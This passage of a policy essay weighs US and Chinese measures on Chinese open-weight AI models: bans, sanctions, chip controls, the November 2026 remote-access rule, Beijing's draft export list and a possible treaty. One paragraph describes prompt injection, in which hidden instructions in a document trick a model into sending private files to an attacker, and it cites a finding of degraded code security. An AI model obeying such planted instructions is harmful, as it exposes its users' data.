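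In the article, a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department opposes an immediate ban because, without published evidence, it would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. The former official wants the government to first test Chinese models quickly, publish the results and set standards that apply to models from any country. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the department's leaders did not publish the results for months.

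Governments can also decline to use Chinese models. Texas and New York barred DeepSeek from government devices in 2025, and the US defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to remove it from its systems. A 2025 bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would extend such limits across federal agencies. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes a gentler approach that starts with voluntary testing standards and later makes them conditions of government contracts, as happened with rules on how defence contractors protect sensitive information. Purchasing limits protect government systems and may influence companies that sell to the government, but they don't bind other users.

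In the summer of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese companies for distilling American models. Sanctions could make it illegal for an American host to pay Moonshot or sign the separate agreement that K3's licence requires of large hosts, but they would not remove copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. Z.ai is already on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names, under the name Zhipu. It has still published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two of the strongest open-weight models of their time.

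| US measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Withdrawn on 30 June |
| Export control on closed models' weights | Repealed in November, never enforced |
| General ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models | Proposed, with no sign that one was in force |
| Limits on government use of DeepSeek | In force at the Pentagon and in some states |
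| Sanctions over distillation | Threatened in the summer |
| Restrictions on exports to Zhipu | In force |

### What a domestic ban would achieve

A ban would do little to stop misuse, as Amodei argued in July. Criminals would ignore it and download the weights from a foreign site or pay a foreign host. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* argues more generally that restricting one model takes an ability away from people who follow the rules but does not remove it from the world. It also notes that Anthropic had made much the same argument against the June order.

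A ban might prevent some casual misuse, because many people who want to use a model as large as K3 depend on a host. But requiring hosts to filter requests and check customers would prevent the same misuse without taking the model away from everyone else. A ban would also deprive defenders of tools such as GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate its July breach.

How much a ban would protect a company's data depends on how the company uses the model. If it sends requests to a service in China, the provider receives whatever they contain, which might include customer records or unpublished code, so a ban on that use would protect the data. If the company runs the weights on its own machines in the United States, it doesn't have to send anything to China, so a ban would add much less protection.

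Running a model locally still carries risks. Chinese models have been unusually vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. These instructions could trick a model with access to private files into sending them to the attacker. The security company CrowdStrike found that when prompts mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. These are good reasons to test a model and limit its access, but they also apply to models from other countries with the same weaknesses.

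A rule could exempt ordinary businesses and cover only sensitive uses, such as defence or power grids. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* warns that this boundary is unstable because a start-up's code may end up with a defence contractor. Even so, a ban on sending sensitive data to services in China, combined with tests for models that run locally, would probably provide most of the security benefit of a general ban at a much lower cost.

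A general ban would do more commercial harm to Chinese developers. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares their strategy to that of the telecoms company Huawei, because the developers give away the weights and sell the technology around them. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Without American customers, their developers would lose revenue and influence, and American developers of open-weight models might benefit.

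An American ban on Chinese open-weight models would not take away their developers' chips, staff or customers in other countries. American businesses would also have to use weaker open-weight models, because the best American ones lag behind the best Chinese ones. A start-up could switch to a closed model, but it would probably pay more and lose the ability to change the weights.

### How a shortage of chips delays open models

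Limits on chips affect models that developers have not yet trained. The time a training run takes is roughly

$$T = \frac{C}{R \times u}$$

where C is the number of operations the run requires, R is the chips' combined top speed in operations per second, and u is the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice. With half as many chips, a developer needs twice as long, or has to train a smaller model or use less data. It also has fewer chips for the experiments that precede the main run and for serving customers afterwards.

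It is hard to tell how much American chip controls have slowed Chinese developers. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders think a shortage of computing power leaves their country about two years behind. Recent tests of published models show a lag of only three to seven months, which suggests that Chinese developers have partly made up for the shortage through better methods, distillation and access to chips abroad.

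Graylin and Rosenwasser regard the chip controls as a warning against trying to deny technology to rivals, because the gap narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. They also suggest that the controls may have pushed China to develop cheaper models and give them away. The gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, though, so its narrowing doesn't show that they had no effect. Another article in Just Security argues that controls may gain time and make the frontier harder to reach, but can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

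Chip shortages may also encourage developers to publish their weights. A company without enough chips to serve users worldwide can let them run its models on their own hardware. Cheung and Wang describe Chinese support for open weights as partly a response to the lack of computing power, and note that public models also give Chinese chipmakers models to design their chips for. Chip controls could therefore weaken or delay Chinese models without making them less open.

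These controls are also a blunt safety measure because they slow developers with strong safeguards as much as those with none. They do nothing about weights that people already have.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Earlier controls mainly restricted where chips could be shipped, so a Chinese company that could not import the most advanced chips could rent them in a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia or Thailand. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot used advanced chips in Thailand and also obtained some directly.

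The US Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. The agency says it aims to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, or in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Computing for recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

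The rule regulates the supply of chips rather than treating each remote session as an export, so it avoids the main legal weakness of the June order. BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from that requirement if the supplier meets reporting conditions.

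According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Total processing performance is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For 16-bit operations, the threshold is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about the combined top speed of 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

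Training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If its chips ran at 40% of their top speed, a data centre just below the threshold could repeat that training run in about 116 days. Kimi K3 uses roughly three times as many weights for each token, so training it on the same amount of text would take about a year. The threshold would therefore allow the training of models like K2 but seriously delay one the size of K3. A company could not easily avoid the threshold by splitting the work between sites, because data centres linked to operate as one are counted together.

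Enforcement is less certain. The exporter's duty depends on what it knows, and a Chinese company may rent through subsidiaries or intermediaries. The rule requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, but they lose business if they look too carefully. Buyers can also divert chips to other countries. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in AI chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and some of those chips may have reached China.

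Data centres abroad whose installed chips were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they risk restrictions on future purchases. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are open to dispute. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January. Any effect on open-weight models will probably take months to appear, because developers may already have trained their next releases.

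### Beijing's own controls

The Chinese government can restrict Chinese open-weight models more directly than the United States can. Tech Policy Press points out that the Chinese government could have stopped the release of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable.

By July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to their best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says the options went as far as barring public release. Cheung and Wang expected a tiered system in which developers could publish basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones in China.

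A draft export list followed on 16 October. China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) proposes controls on 23 AI technologies. It excludes technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so it does not attempt to recall published weights, which would be impossible. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for foreign use. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights* interpreted the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models.

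The exports the draft would ban include AI that generates and alters malicious code, and the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities would need a licence. Strong general models can do this too, and Z.ai advertises the ability in GLM-5.3, so the draft's effect would depend largely on whether officials apply the list to general models or only to specialised tools.

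For now, the Chinese government seems to want to oversee open releases rather than stop them. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that open-source AI releases would qualify for automatic licences, approved almost as soon as the company files. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by 22 October, according to a social media account linked to Chinese state television and cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, after the registration requirement had taken effect. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is letting the supply of open models continue while making clear that it can cut it off.

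The Chinese draft applies to transfers of the underlying technology but not to foreign access through websites, apps and APIs. The American order of June, by contrast, restricted access to models whose weights never left Anthropic's control. The Chinese approach is more relevant to open-weight models because it applies before publication. But automatic approval will not stop a dangerous release if it involves no safety test.

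### What an agreement would require

An effective agreement to restrict publication would have to include at least the United States and China, and eventually any other country whose developers can train such models. The Chinese ministry says it wants talks, based on mutual respect and equality, about the spread of AI technology and the loss of control over it. American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in July, so the two governments have some contact on AI.

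They would first need to agree on which abilities make a model too dangerous to publish and how to test for them. The United States and nine other governments already share testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but China is not a member. The American test of cyber abilities is classified, so it could not serve as a common standard unless officials disclosed at least part of it.

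Inspectors would also have to remove a model's safeguards and test it before its developer published it. They would need access to the weights, or a way to fine-tune the model on the developer's machines. Neither government is likely to let its rival copy its best models, so a neutral testing site or a secure system for remote tests might be necessary. If the agreement allowed developers to keep dangerous models private, each side would also need to trust that the other could protect them from theft.

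An agreement to restrict the publication of model weights should be easier to reach than one to restrict development. Both governments may want strong hacking models for their own use, but neither gains much when criminals can download one. The June order and the Chinese draft were both partly responses to AI that finds or exploits software flaws, so the two governments already share some concern. They could begin with a narrow promise to block the release of weights for models above an agreed level of capability in cybersecurity or biology, and to share evidence when a developer approaches that level.
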